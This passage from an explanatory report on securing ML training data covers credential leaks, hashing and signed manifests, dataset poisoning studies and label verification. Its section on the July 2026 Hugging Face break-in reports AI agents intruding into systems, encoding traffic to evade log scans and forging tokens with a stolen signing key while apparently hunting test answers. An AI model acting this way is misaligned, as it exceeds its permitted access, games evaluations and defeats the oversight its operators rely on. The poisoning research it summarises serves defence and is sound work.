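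Most of the 221,303 credentials would be no use for changing training data. Many of the 8,594 working database logins, for example, seemed to belong to tutorials and side projects. The most relevant credentials were the 787 working Hugging Face tokens, which are keys to accounts on the platform. Of these, 237 had write access and 70 had administrative rights over an organisation. One person who administered several organisations that publish training data had left a write token in one of their datasets. The scan also found upload tokens in datasets from a data-labelling company.

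These findings show that outsiders could have changed some datasets, but they are not evidence that anyone did. Truffle Security used the keys only to check that they worked and to measure what they gave access to. Hugging Face likewise found no sign of tampering with public datasets after the July break-in, although the intruder had collected credentials from its internal systems.

Deleting a leaked key from a dataset doesn't make the key safe, because other copies usually survive. Ayrey found 44% of the keys in more than one dataset. One had spread to 1,131 datasets through a collection of chat logs, after someone pasted it into a ChatGPT conversation. The owner has to rotate the key, which means replacing it and cancelling the old one, but many owners never do. Hugging Face scans new uploads and emails the publisher when it finds a working key, yet many keys stay active after the warning.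 Help Net Security's *TruffleHog AWS Analyze reduces remediation time on leaked AWS credentials* (2026) reports another Truffle Security study in which 88% of 64,024 leaked AWS keys still worked and the median key had been active for five years.

Scanners also miss keys in formats they have no pattern for. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) examined public code collected for training language models. GitHub, which hosts the code, blocks uploads that contain keys it recognises, and this roughly halved the rate at which such keys reached public code. But 51.8% of the keys that still worked were in formats the block doesn't cover.

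The payments firm would probably benefit more from scanning the places where a key to its data store might end up, such as code, notebooks and chat logs, than from scanning the payments themselves. If it finds a key with write access, it should rotate the key immediately and then find out how long it was exposed. The scan can't show whether anyone used the key. To find out what changed while the key was exposed, the firm needs a signed version of the dataset from before the leak.

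### Masking changes the records too

Firms often use a scanner's findings to mask personal data. Microsoft says Presidio can replace a detected item with the name of its type, delete it, hash it or cover some of its characters, all of which change the record. If the payments firm masks the names and card numbers in all 1,000,000 payments, every record will differ from the approved version, so comparing whole records will no longer reveal the 200 altered labels.

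The firm can avoid this by comparing columns instead. A masking job should change only the cardholder and card-number columns, so the label column should be identical before and after. If 200 labels differ, something other than masking changed them. Once the masked dataset passes this check, the firm should approve and sign it as a new version, because the original signature no longer matches it.

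Masking free text can introduce errors even when no attacker is involved. A model that recognises names might mistake "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease" for a patient's surname and mask it, removing the diagnosis from the note. Before approving masked notes, someone should therefore compare a sample with the originals.

Masking can also remove the details the firm needs to check a record against its source. To find out whether a payment labelled "legitimate" really was, the firm might search the card issuer's records for a dispute. If the two sets of records share only the card number, the firm's ability to match them depends on how that number was masked.

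Google Cloud's *De-identify and re-identify sensitive data* describes a method that encrypts each value into a token, a substitute string that the firm can turn back into the original with the right key. The same card number always produces the same token under the same key, so the firm can still match records across tables. Google Cloud calls this property "referential integrity", and it can hold even if the linked values are false. The service can also generate a temporary key and discard it after use. Google Cloud warns that tokens made this way are consistent only within a single request, and advises against the option for anyone who may need to recover the data.

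| Treatment of the card number | What remains | Can the firm match it to the issuer's record? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it or replace it with its type | Nothing that distinguishes one card from another | No |
| Cover all but the last four digits | One of 10,000 possible endings | Only roughly, since about 100 of the million payments share each ending |
| Encrypt it with a key the firm keeps | The same token each time the card appears | Yes, by recovering the number or encrypting the issuer's copy with the same key |
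| Encrypt it with a key the firm discards | A token that is consistent within one request | No |

A simpler solution is to give every payment a random record number before masking and keep that number in both versions. The people who train the model can then use the masked copy, while a few authorised staff use the record number to find the original payment and check it with the issuer. This increases the privacy risk, because the firm has to keep the original data, under tight access controls, for as long as it may need to check its labels. If it deletes the originals and the link to them, it may never find out whether those 200 payments were fraudulent.

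## Proving that stored records have not been changed

If the payments firm took a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved data before a key leaked, and stored it where the key gave no access, the firm can compare the current data with that fingerprint to find exactly which records changed while the key was exposed. The comparison has no alarm threshold, so one altered label in a million records is as detectable as a million altered labels.

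### Hashing the approved version

The firm first chooses a version of the records to approve and copies it to read-only storage. Payments that arrive afterwards go into a later version. The firm also sets a single format for writing each record as bytes, including the field order and date format, because the same payment written in two ways would produce different hashes.

A program then hashes every record. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns a record of any length into a 256-bit hash. Changing one character of the record changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another record with the same hash.

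The hash has to cover the label as well as the payment details. Labels for images and audio are easy to miss because they are often stored in a separate spreadsheet. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars in a collection of about 9,600 traffic recordings. The training set had only about 182 trucks, so 48 was a large share of them. The trained model then mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The recordings had not changed, so hashes of the audio files alone would all have matched. Dahme's remedy is to hash each recording's identifier, label and file hashes together.

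### Combining a million hashes into one

The hashes of a million payments take up 32 megabytes. A Merkle tree condenses them into a single hash. The program sorts the record hashes by record number, joins them in neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair:

parent = H(left ‖ right),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one value follows the other. This turns 1,000,000 hashes into 500,000. The program repeats the step, passing the last hash up unpaired whenever the number is odd, and after twenty rounds only one hash remains, called the root. Nineteen rounds would be enough for at most 2¹⁹ = 524,288 records, and twenty are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Changing any record changes its own hash, the parent of that hash, and so on up to the root.

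The tree also lets the firm prove that one payment belonged to the approved version without disclosing the other 999,999. The firm gives an auditor the payment and twenty hashes, one from each level, which total 640 bytes. The auditor hashes the payment, combines the result with the first of the twenty hashes, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final result equals the approved root, the payment was in the dataset exactly as shown, including its label.

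### Finding the 200 relabelled payments

If the firm rebuilds the tree after the relabelling, the new root will differ from the approved one, which shows that something has changed. A program can find the altered records by comparing the two trees from the top down and skipping any branch whose hashes match. With 200 altered records, it needs at most about 5,300 comparisons. Rehashing a million payments to build the new tree is slower, but should still take an ordinary computer only seconds.

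Matching hashes by position works for relabelling, but deleting one record shifts all the later ones and makes them appear changed. The firm should therefore match hashes by record number when the two versions differ in length. The three ways of lowering the pattern's fraud rate then look quite different from one another.

| Alteration | Record numbers | Hashes of records in both versions |
|---|---|---|
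| 200 fraud labels changed | Identical | 200 differ |
| 1,600 payments added | 1,600 appear only in the new version | All match |
| 200 fraud payments deleted | 200 appear only in the approved version | All match |

A changed hash identifies the altered record but not the altered field, so the firm should keep a copy of the approved version as well as its hashes. If it has lost the copy and suspects the labels, it can put "fraud" back into each of the 200 records and hash them again. If a record's new hash matches the approved one, its old label was "fraud". An outsider who knew a payment's other details could learn its label the same way, so a firm that publishes its hashes should add a secret random value to each record before hashing it.

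A legitimate change to every record, such as the conversion to Greenwich time, would hide the 200 altered labels among a million differing hashes. To find them, the firm can rerun the conversion on the approved version and compare the output with the current data. Only the 200 relabelled payments will differ.

### Signing the root and logging it

An intruder who could replace both the records and the stored root could build a new tree from the altered records. The firm therefore signs the root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signed list of record numbers and hashes is the dataset's manifest. The private key and the signed root belong in a separate account that has different administrators and gives no write access to anyone who can edit payments.

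A signature alone does not show that a version is current. Last year's dataset still has a valid signature, so someone could restore it and undo a year of corrected labels. The signed statement should include a version number, a date and a record count, and the firm should record the statement in an append-only log.

In a simple log of this kind, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Editing an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest one can detect the edit. The firm could send that hash to its outside auditor every evening. If no such copy exists, an administrator could rewrite the whole log undetected. Larger logs use a Merkle tree, which lets an auditor confirm that a manifest is in the log without recomputing every hash. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes this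 method for software that connects language models to outside tools.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommended in May 2025 that organisations sign the original data and that whoever revises it sign the revision. A signature ties each change to a particular key. An ordinary change history is weaker evidence. Many teams track datasets with git, a version-control program that restricts who may upload changes but does not check the author's name attached to them. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* points out that a user can upload a change under Elon Musk's name.

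The agencies also want these signatures to resist quantum computers. Dahme uses ML-DSA, a standard that NIST published in 2024 for this purpose, because someone with a future quantum computer might forge old approvals that use today's common signatures. The log would also help detect such forgeries, since an approval forged in 2035 and dated 2026 would have no entry among those from 2026.

No one person should control every step. In the payments firm, one employee could propose label corrections, a second could review the differences and sign the new version, and a third could run the log. Clark and Wilson recommended this division of work for accounting systems. It means that a dishonest employee needs either an accomplice or a careless reviewer.

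### Checking again before every training run

A manifest helps only if someone compares the data with it. The agencies advise keeping training data in an append-only, cryptographically signed database where feasible, although they accept that an organisation may need to delete old material. A lasting change to an item, such as cropping an image, should be saved as a new entry and documented. Each training run should begin by verifying the database's certificate. If the check fails, the agencies say to "abort the training" and audit the whole database for modifications.

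The guidance does not specify what the certificate check includes. A certificate ordinarily shows who owns a signing key, so it can be valid even if the data has changed. Before training, the firm should check the certificate, use the key to verify the signature on the approved root, and recompute the root from the records it is about to use to confirm that the two roots match. All three checks must pass.

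Aborting the job on a hash mismatch is a sensible default, because a false alarm only delays training, whereas a model trained on doubtful records may have to be withdrawn. By contrast, when GitHub (2025) added automatic hash checks for files passed between steps of its build service, a mismatch produced only a warning and the job continued, though GitHub said this might change in a later release. A warning in a long log is easy to miss, so the program that starts a training job should stop if it finds a mismatch.

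### What current tools attest

The most established tool for signing machine-learning files is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. It lists every file with its hash and signs the list. To verify the files, the software checks the signature, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the list, according to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*. OMS supports ordinary key pairs, certificates and Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity. With Sigstore, the user states whose signature to expect, as in the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, because a valid signature from a stranger doesn't show that the files are unchanged.

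NVIDIA signs its published models with OMS, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle platform has adopted it too. Its use for datasets is less settled. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific computing, proposed extending it to them. An Internet-Draft by Sharif proposes signed statements about training data, but it is an individual's proposal, not an agreed standard. OMS also works on whole files, so if the payments firm kept its million records in one file, OMS would show that the file had changed but not which 200 payments to examine.

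The firm also needs to link the signed dataset to the model, because it could approve one version and train on another, by mistake or deliberately. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a prototype platform that runs the training job itself and produces a signed bill of materials, which lists the dataset, the settings and the resulting model. It also signs a record of the training step in the in-toto format. If the firm later found 200 false labels in version 12, such records would show which models it had trained on that version.

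| Tool | What a valid result attests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OMS | The files match a list signed by the expected person or key | Whether the contents were right when that person signed |
| Signed git revision | The holder of a particular key made the revision | Whether the revision was correct |
| GitHub's file check | The downloaded file is identical to the uploaded one | Whether the uploaded file was the approved one |
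| *AIBoMGen* | The platform recorded a training job with these inputs and outputs | Whether the platform's own software and key were secure |
| Content credentials | A media file carries signed information about its origin and edits | Whether the picture or text is true |

The agencies recommend content credentials for tracking media, and they quote an explicit warning that the metadata alone cannot establish whether content is true.

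Someone who distrusts the firm may want more than its signed account of the training run. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which uses Merkle trees in a system for valuing training documents, concedes that its records do not prove that the training computation was correct. One way to check the computation is to repeat part of it. In *OVIG* (2026), the company doing the training commits in advance to the Merkle roots of the dataset and starting model, and to rules for preprocessing and training. A committee can later replay selected steps. Replays need careful design because, as *SciCheck* (2026) notes, researchers have shown that people can fabricate convincing training logs for less than the cost of honest training. Cryptographers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which would show that a computation used the committed data without revealing it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*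 (2025) proposes them for fine-tuning, and observes that verifying the training is "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

This would be excessive for the payments firm, which trains its own models. A signed record of the dataset root, the code version and the hash of the finished model is easy to produce, and the firm could use it to answer most of the questions an investigator is likely to ask.

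### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that ten large image datasets were open to the substitution mentioned earlier, in which the listed addresses stay the same but the images behind them change. They called it split-view poisoning because the publisher and the later user see different data. In one collection of about 400 million images, some 183 million had changed within about nine months of release, but when they checked a few thousand websites for signs of such poisoning, they found nothing that appeared malicious.

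Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers add a SHA-256 hash of each image to the dataset's list of image URLs, and that the downloading software discard any image that doesn't match. This stops attackers from substituting images, but it also discards pictures that a website has merely resized or compressed. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, they found 2.9 million still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still available. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more of them, but an attacker can alter a picture in harmful ways without changing its perceptual hash.

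Six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download program. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no such hashes. Two older face datasets had included them for years, but most of the popular scripts for downloading those datasets never checked them.

LAION (2024), the non-profit behind several of the affected datasets, says it computed hashes for its collection of more than five billion images in early 2023, in response to this research. Its revised collection, Re-LAION-5B, uses them to keep out images that nobody has checked. LAION describes these as MD5 hashes, an older type that lets researchers deliberately create two files with the same hash. An attacker would still find it impractical to replace a stranger's image, but one who supplied the original could have prepared a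 substitute with the same hash in advance. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

The hashes also date from early 2023, while the collection drew on web pages gathered up to September 2022. They can show that an image is the same as when it was hashed, but not that it is the same as when LAION first collected it. They also did not show whether an image belonged in the collection. LAION withdrew the collection in December 2023 after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child abuse images in it, and later used its stored hashes to help find and remove 2,236 such links.

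Users of shared data also need to specify which version they want. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel examined 1,668 popular code repositories that use a Hugging Face library and found that 99% were configured in a way that left them open to silent model substitution. Code that requests a dataset by name can have the same problem, since the name may later refer to a newer version. Requesting a particular revision by its hash avoids this.

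### What Hugging Face could and could not verify

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, it described its container images (packaged software ready to run) and published packages as "verified clean". For public models and datasets, it said only that it had found "no evidence of tampering", a claim that rests on a different kind of work.

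Hugging Face's published images and packages matched their expected hashes, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Changing a single byte would have made the comparison fail, so the match is good evidence that the files had not changed since the company calculated the hashes, assuming that the agents could not also change the hashes. The comparison would not reveal harmful code added before then, so the company's separate review of its source code was important too. The agents had gained write access to the source code, but the review found no unauthorised changes.

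The statement about datasets describes what a search found, which depends on the records available and the method used. In the same investigation, the agents had encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after decoding the traffic. An investigator who stopped after the simple scan could truthfully have said that there was no evidence of the other thefts.

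Hugging Face did not explain why it described the datasets differently. It probably did so because it builds its own packages and knows what they should contain, whereas other people upload the public datasets and revise them whenever they like. The platform can detect a revision, but often only the publisher knows whether it was intended.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says that the agents accessed the contents of five customer datasets and that no others were affected. This is more definite than the company's first statement and better supported because of the reconstruction, but it still depends on the actions that investigators recovered. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident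 in Plain English* calls such statements "bounded findings" and recommends reporting access, modification and publication separately.

Tampering seems unlikely in this case because the agents appear to have been looking for the answers to a test. A publisher could confirm that a particular dataset was unchanged by comparing the current files with a signed manifest from before July 9, when the campaign began. A publisher without an earlier copy or a manifest would have to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

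### How false records can pass every check

A firm that follows the whole procedure can still train on false labels, for example if its own code changes the records after verification. A data-cleaning step might set the label of every payment in the narrow pattern to "legitimate" while loading the data into memory. The stored records would still match the approved root, but the model would learn from the altered copies in memory. The agencies' storage advice doesn't cover this well, because the agencies ask for a new database entry only when a change is lasting.

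*Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating datasets and models, is based on the principle that pipelines need verification at every step. Dahme similarly has each stage sign its output before the next stage uses it. This detects changes made between stages, but a stage with compromised code would sign its own altered output. The firm therefore has to review and sign the code as well, and ideally run the approved code on a separate machine to confirm that it produces the same training records. The firm should also train from the same read-only copy it verified, so that nobody can swap the files between the check and training.

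An attacker could also steal the signing key. According to noze, the agents at Hugging Face obtained a key that signs login tokens and used it to issue valid tokens. A thief with the payments firm's dataset key could approve the relabelled version in the same way, and the signature would verify. *AIBoMGen*'s prototype is exposed to this because one key signs everything it produces, although its design allows for separate keys at later stages. Storing the key in a device that never releases it makes theft harder, and requiring signatures from two people means that one stolen key isn't enough. If a theft does occur, approvals logged before it remain credible, and the firm can re-examine the later ones.

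An authorised editor can change the 200 labels without stealing a key, sign the revision as themselves and give "routine corrections" as the reason. All the cryptographic checks will pass, because they establish who made the change, not whether it was right. Detection therefore depends on the reviewer. A list of 200 changes that all relabel fraud as legitimate and all fit one narrow pattern should make the reviewer suspicious. The same changes would be much easier to miss among 20,000 genuine corrections, so the reviewer should see changes grouped by merchant category and direction of the label change, as well as individually. Carelessness is probably a greater risk than conspiracy, since people who approve long lists every week tend to stop reading them.

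The last gap is that hashing cannot detect data that was already false when the firm first hashed it. Dahme concludes that cryptographic controls are the only reliable defence against the attacks studied, but also lists a compromised labelling company as a possible attacker. If that company supplies false labels from the start, signing its delivery only preserves the false labels. Public snapshots have the same weakness. Volunteers usually remove vandalism from Wikipedia quickly, but if a snapshot captures a false edit first, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently and the snapshot's hash will always match. Carlini and colleagues estimated that someone who timed edits well could affect up to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, before allowing for obstacles such as bans. They suggested holding each snapshot back while editors corrected it. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day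 would raise the share of malicious edits caught from about 50% to 90%.

Taking the first hash earlier narrows this gap. If the labelling contractor signs each batch on delivery, the firm can at least tell whether a false label came from the contractor or from a later edit. The firm still has to check whether the delivered labels were true by comparing them with evidence from outside the dataset, such as the cardholders' complaints.

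## Checking records against facts, rules and independent sources

A hash check compares a record with an earlier copy of itself. To check whether the record is true, the payments firm has to compare it with something else, such as another field, a ledger that someone else keeps or a second labeller's opinion. Some comparisons take seconds for the whole store, while others take an investigator several minutes per payment, so the firm should start with the quickest.

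### Rules that link several fields

A sensitive-data scanner mostly checks one value at a time, whereas a rule can compare several fields. For example, the firm might require that no refund exceeds the original payment, and that any payment an investigator closed as "confirmed fraud" has the label "fraud". A program can test such rules on a million records very quickly. The firm only needs someone who knows the business well enough to write them.

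The second rule would catch all 200 relabelled payments if the records include the investigator's finding and whoever changed the labels left that field alone. Someone who can edit the whole record can change both fields so that the payment satisfies the rule. If the table holds only the amount, time, merchant and label, no rule can detect the change, because "legitimate" is a possible label for any payment.

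Rules also reject legitimate records. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that the United States reports HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, as a percentage, while Britain and the EU use millimoles per mole. A range rule written for percentages would reject ordinary British results. A rule that a payment's currency must match the card's country would catch the swapped yen and euro payments that PSI and the KS test missed, but it would also flag every yen payment a French tourist makes in Tokyo with a French card. The firm could count the mismatches instead. If it normally sees forty yen payments a week from French cards, a thousand would be worth investigating.

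### Reconciliation with the chargeback ledger

A chargeback is a bank's reversal of a payment that the cardholder disputed. The bank that processes the firm's payments keeps its own ledger of chargebacks, with a reason for each. The firm matches this ledger to the training store by record number and lists every payment marked as fraud in the ledger but as legitimate in the training store.

If cardholders disputed 160 of the 200 relabelled payments, the list will contain those 160, all from one pattern of 400 payments. The firm doesn't need to know the pattern in advance. The check works even if a contractor supplied the false labels before the firm approved its dataset, which a hash comparison cannot detect.

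A mismatch does not prove tampering, because some customers dispute purchases they did make, and the firm's investigators may have been right to label those payments legitimate. The firm should expect some mismatches everywhere and look for places where they cluster. The comparison will also miss the 40 frauds that nobody disputed. Chargebacks can arrive months after a payment, so recent records will look cleaner than they are until the firm repeats the comparison.

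The ledger must also be independent of the training store. If the data team keeps a copy in the same account, whoever altered the labels could alter the copy too. The firm should get the ledger directly from the bank.

A hospital can compare the diagnoses in its training data with the pathology laboratory's own reports. Text from the web is much harder to check because there is rarely an independent record to compare it with.

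### Counts that reveal deletions

The firm needs a count from outside the store to detect deletions. Its bank can supply the daily number and total value of payments, which the firm can compare with its own figures. If someone deleted 200 fraud records before approval, the store would contain 999,800 payments and the bank's statements would show 1,000,000.

The two figures should agree exactly, so a difference of even one record needs an explanation.

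Counts can also reveal relabelling. If the fraud department's case system lists 20,000 confirmed frauds and the training store has 19,800 fraud labels, 200 labels are missing.

Matching totals are weaker evidence than matching lists. If someone removed 200 payments and added 200 invented ones, the count would stay the same, but comparing record IDs would normally reveal the swap. Some gaps are innocent, because firms remove duplicates and delete some customers' data on request. The firm should log each removal with a reason so that it can calculate how many records to expect. Web text often has no correct total to compare with, since nobody knows how many accurate pages about influenza a collection should contain.

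### How many records to check by hand

The remaining checks cost something for every record, so most firms will apply them to a sample. If a share *q* of the records is altered, and a check always recognises an altered record, then *n* random checks find at least one with probability

P = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

For a probability of 95%, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*), which is roughly 3/*q* when *q* is small.

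| Where the firm samples | Records | Altered | Share altered | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.02% | About 15,000 |
| Merchant category | 40,000 | 200 | 0.5% | About 600 |
| Narrow pattern | 400 | 200 | 50% | 5 |

If the firm checks five payments that fit the pattern, its chance of finding at least one altered record is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If it samples only those labelled "legitimate", of which 200 in 350 are mislabelled, four checks give almost the same chance.

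Checking 15,000 records from across the whole store at ten minutes each would take 2,500 hours, and on average the sample would include only three of the altered records. The firm might not recognise those three as deliberate changes, because if 1% of its labels are wrong through ordinary mistakes, the sample will also contain about 150 such errors.

Dividing the store into small groups only slightly reduces the number of checks. A million payments make 2,500 groups of 400, and five checks in each group comes to 12,500, which is not much less than 15,000. This approach also works only if one of the groups happens to match the altered pattern. The firm can make far fewer checks if it knows where to look, and it could learn that with almost no extra work from a cluster of mismatches with the chargeback ledger.

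### Independent relabelling

In independent relabelling, a second group of people labels a sample of records without seeing the stored labels, and the firm compares the two sets. For payments, the second group needs evidence of what actually happened, because fraudulent and honest payments in the narrow pattern look so alike that anyone who sees only the payment details can do little more than guess. Images and documents usually contain enough information to be labelled on their own.

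Raw agreement is misleading when one label is rare. If two people each label 2% of payments as fraud at random, they will agree on about 96% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Even so, an overall kappa can hide the altered labels. If the second group relabelled all 1,000,000 payments perfectly, the kappa between their labels and the stored ones would be 0.995 overall but only 0.16 within the narrow pattern. The firm should calculate agreement separately for each merchant category and each kind of payment, and check whether the disagreements all go in one direction.

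Confident learning is an automated alternative to relabelling by hand. A model trained on the stored labels flags those to which it assigns a low probability. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection with 400,000 document labels, reports that the method failed there because it assumes that errors are rare. The collection had many errors, and they kept recurring in the same direction because nobody had defined the boundaries between categories. The model therefore learned the wrong convention and assigned high probabilities to wrong labels. The audit concluded that only human review could establish the error rate.

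The payments firm has few false labels overall, but they are frequent within the pattern, and all of them mark fraud as legitimate. A model trained on these labels gives each payment in the pattern a 12.5% chance of fraud, so it would rate the 200 false "legitimate" labels as probably right and the 50 remaining "fraud" labels as probably wrong. If the firm accepted the model's suggested corrections, it could delete the last true evidence of fraud in the pattern.

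Human labellers can make the same mistake if they work for the same contractor or follow the same unclear instructions. A second group of labellers should ideally come from a different company, and the firm should settle any disagreement by rechecking the evidence rather than by majority vote.

### Comparing text with a knowledge graph

For factual text, a knowledge graph can do part of what the chargeback ledger does for payments. It is a database of facts stored as links between things, such as a link marked "treats" from a drug to a disease. A program can extract claims from a text and look for them in the graph.

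The best-known test of this idea against data poisoning is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2025), the source of the 0.001% figure mentioned earlier. According to TechSpot, the researchers started from The Pile, a large public collection of training text, and chose twenty topics from each of three areas: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these sixty topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing but false medical text, used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the areas, and trained models on the altered collections.

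The models produced more misinformation about the altered topics and more harmful content about other medical subjects. The researchers then lowered the share of false text step by step. With 0.001% of the training data replaced, inaccurate responses became about 5% more likely, according to a digest for physicians by Carew. The p-value of 0.038 is fairly weak evidence for an effect at this smallest share, but the evidence for the larger shares doesn't depend on it. Carew also notes that the study used only one training dataset.

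Five standard medical benchmarks showed no comparable difference between the altered and unaltered models. One likely reason is that a benchmark score averages over many questions, few of which concern the altered topics. Another is that choosing the best of several listed answers is easier than writing a safe one.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found something similar when they trained one model on false statements about capital cities and another on true versions of the same statements. On a general test of 14,042 questions, the first model scored only 0.31 percentage points below the second, a difference small enough to be chance. Both scored more than four points below the original model, so a developer who saw the drop would probably have blamed the extra training rather than the false facts.

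Alber and colleagues also built a screen. It recognises medical terms in a model's output and cross-references the phrases with a biomedical knowledge graph. NYU Langone, where the senior researcher is a neurosurgeon, says that it works with any model, in nearly real time and on consumer hardware. Its recall, the share of harmful content that it caught, was 91.9%, and its F1 score was 85.7%, as *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) also reports. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

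F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Together the two figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one alarm in five was false. This is a good result for an automatic check on free text, but the researchers applied the screen to the trained models' output, not to the training data.

### What the same screen would need on training text

*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* describes a similar system, FAITH, in more detail. In it, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o to break a passage into claims with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "antibiotics – cure – influenza". The software maps the subject and object to standard medical concepts, so that "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" count as the same thing. It then finds the shortest path between the two concepts in a graph with more than 23 million links, and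 scores the claim by

W = S / [ Σᵢ exp(100 · PR(*e*ᵢ)) / *u*ᵢ₋₁ + 1/*u*ₗ ].

Here S is the average similarity between the relations on the path and the relation in the claim. The sum runs over the concepts *e*ᵢ in the middle of the path, and PR is higher for concepts that are more central in the graph. Each *u* measures how closely one relation on the path is associated with the claimed relation, and *u*ₗ is the value for the last relation. A direct link has no concepts in the middle, so its score is S × *u*ₗ. Each extra step increases the denominator and so lowers the score, and a step through a general concept such as "disease" lowers it more.

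The false claim about influenza shows why checking against a graph is harder than looking up a fact. A graph might not link antibiotics directly to influenza but still connect them through bacterial pneumonia, which antibiotics treat and which is a complication of influenza. The claim could then get a weak positive score rather than a negative one, so someone has to decide how low a score must be before the passage is suspect.

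Zhou and colleagues compared FAITH with the judgement of 20 British clinicians. Its scores had a correlation of 0.696 with theirs, far better than older text measures. When the clinicians marked the single most incorrect claim in an answer, FAITH found it with an F1 of 0.62. Finding that claim is a stricter task than deciding whether a passage is harmful, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 85.7% for the other screen. A firm that wants to correct training text rather than discard it would need to know which sentence is wrong.

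Using such a screen on training data instead of outputs raises several further problems, including how to handle gaps in the graph. FAITH sets aside any claim whose terms it cannot match. If the firm keeps these claims in its training text, false statements about a new drug will get through, but removing them will also remove much of the latest research.

Training text also contains false statements for good reasons. A history of medicine may describe treatments that doctors no longer use, and an article that debunks a rumour has to repeat it. A program that reduces "some people wrongly believe that antibiotics cure influenza" to a subject, a relation and an object can easily lose the words "wrongly believe", and errors at this stage carry through to the final score.

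Applying FAITH to The Pile would also take much more computation, because FAITH prompts a language model over several rounds to extract the claims in each passage, and The Pile has millions of passages on the sixty topics alone. Checking only the records that seem to matter most would reduce the work. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, did this for models that summarise documents. They ranked the training examples by influence, an estimate of how much one training record changed a particular model output, and ran consistency checks only on the top of the list. Between 85% and 92% of the examples they flagged were poisoned. Their task was easier because each summary came with the document it was supposed to match, and at least 2.5% of the training examples were poisoned.

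The graph also needs protection. FAITH became less accurate when Zhou and colleagues removed a fifth of the graph's concepts or added many false links. A firm should sign its graph like any other dataset and know where its facts came from. A graph built automatically from web pages may contain the same false claims as the training text.

A text can mislead even when a checker finds nothing wrong with its figures. Tian and Rizoiu studied Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had charged 24 people over fires they allegedly lit deliberately, while 183 had faced legal action of some kind. The claim that there had been arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on these posts, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

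The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. Models learned the false story from the misleading wording about arrests even when the training text gave the correct figure of 24. A screen that checked only the number would have passed that text, so it would also need to compare "arrested for arson" with what the police reported.

### Review by a language model

A language model can check records that no graph covers, without a prepared list of facts. A developer gives it each record and asks whether the label or statement is correct. Published results for this method vary greatly.

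*Adjudicator* (You and Paul, 2025) used 1,000 product listings from an online shop, half of them in the wrong category. A single model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, caught 190 of the 500 wrong labels (38%) and also flagged about 98 of the 500 correct ones (roughly 20%), giving a precision of 66%. When three copies with different instructions voted, they caught 45% of the wrong labels and flagged about 8% of the correct ones.

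In tests by You and Paul, the models found no errors when given neutral instructions, because they tended to agree with whatever label they saw. They had to be told to act as sceptical auditors.

A third version of the system reached a precision of 100% and a recall of 98%, but its input depended on the answer it was supposed to find. It used the distance in the shop's category tree between the stored category and the true one. A firm checking real labels would not know the true category, so the results without the tree are a better guide to what it could expect.

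*SynthAVE* (2026) reports much better figures for a panel of language models that checked product descriptions. The panel found 95.2% of the bad labels, and 98.0% of its alarms were correct. These figures may be somewhat too high, because an error that both the panel and the original labeller made could count as a correct answer. Experts settled the 1,416 cases in which the panel disagreed with the original labels, but where the two agreed, the researchers generally accepted the label and audited only a sample.

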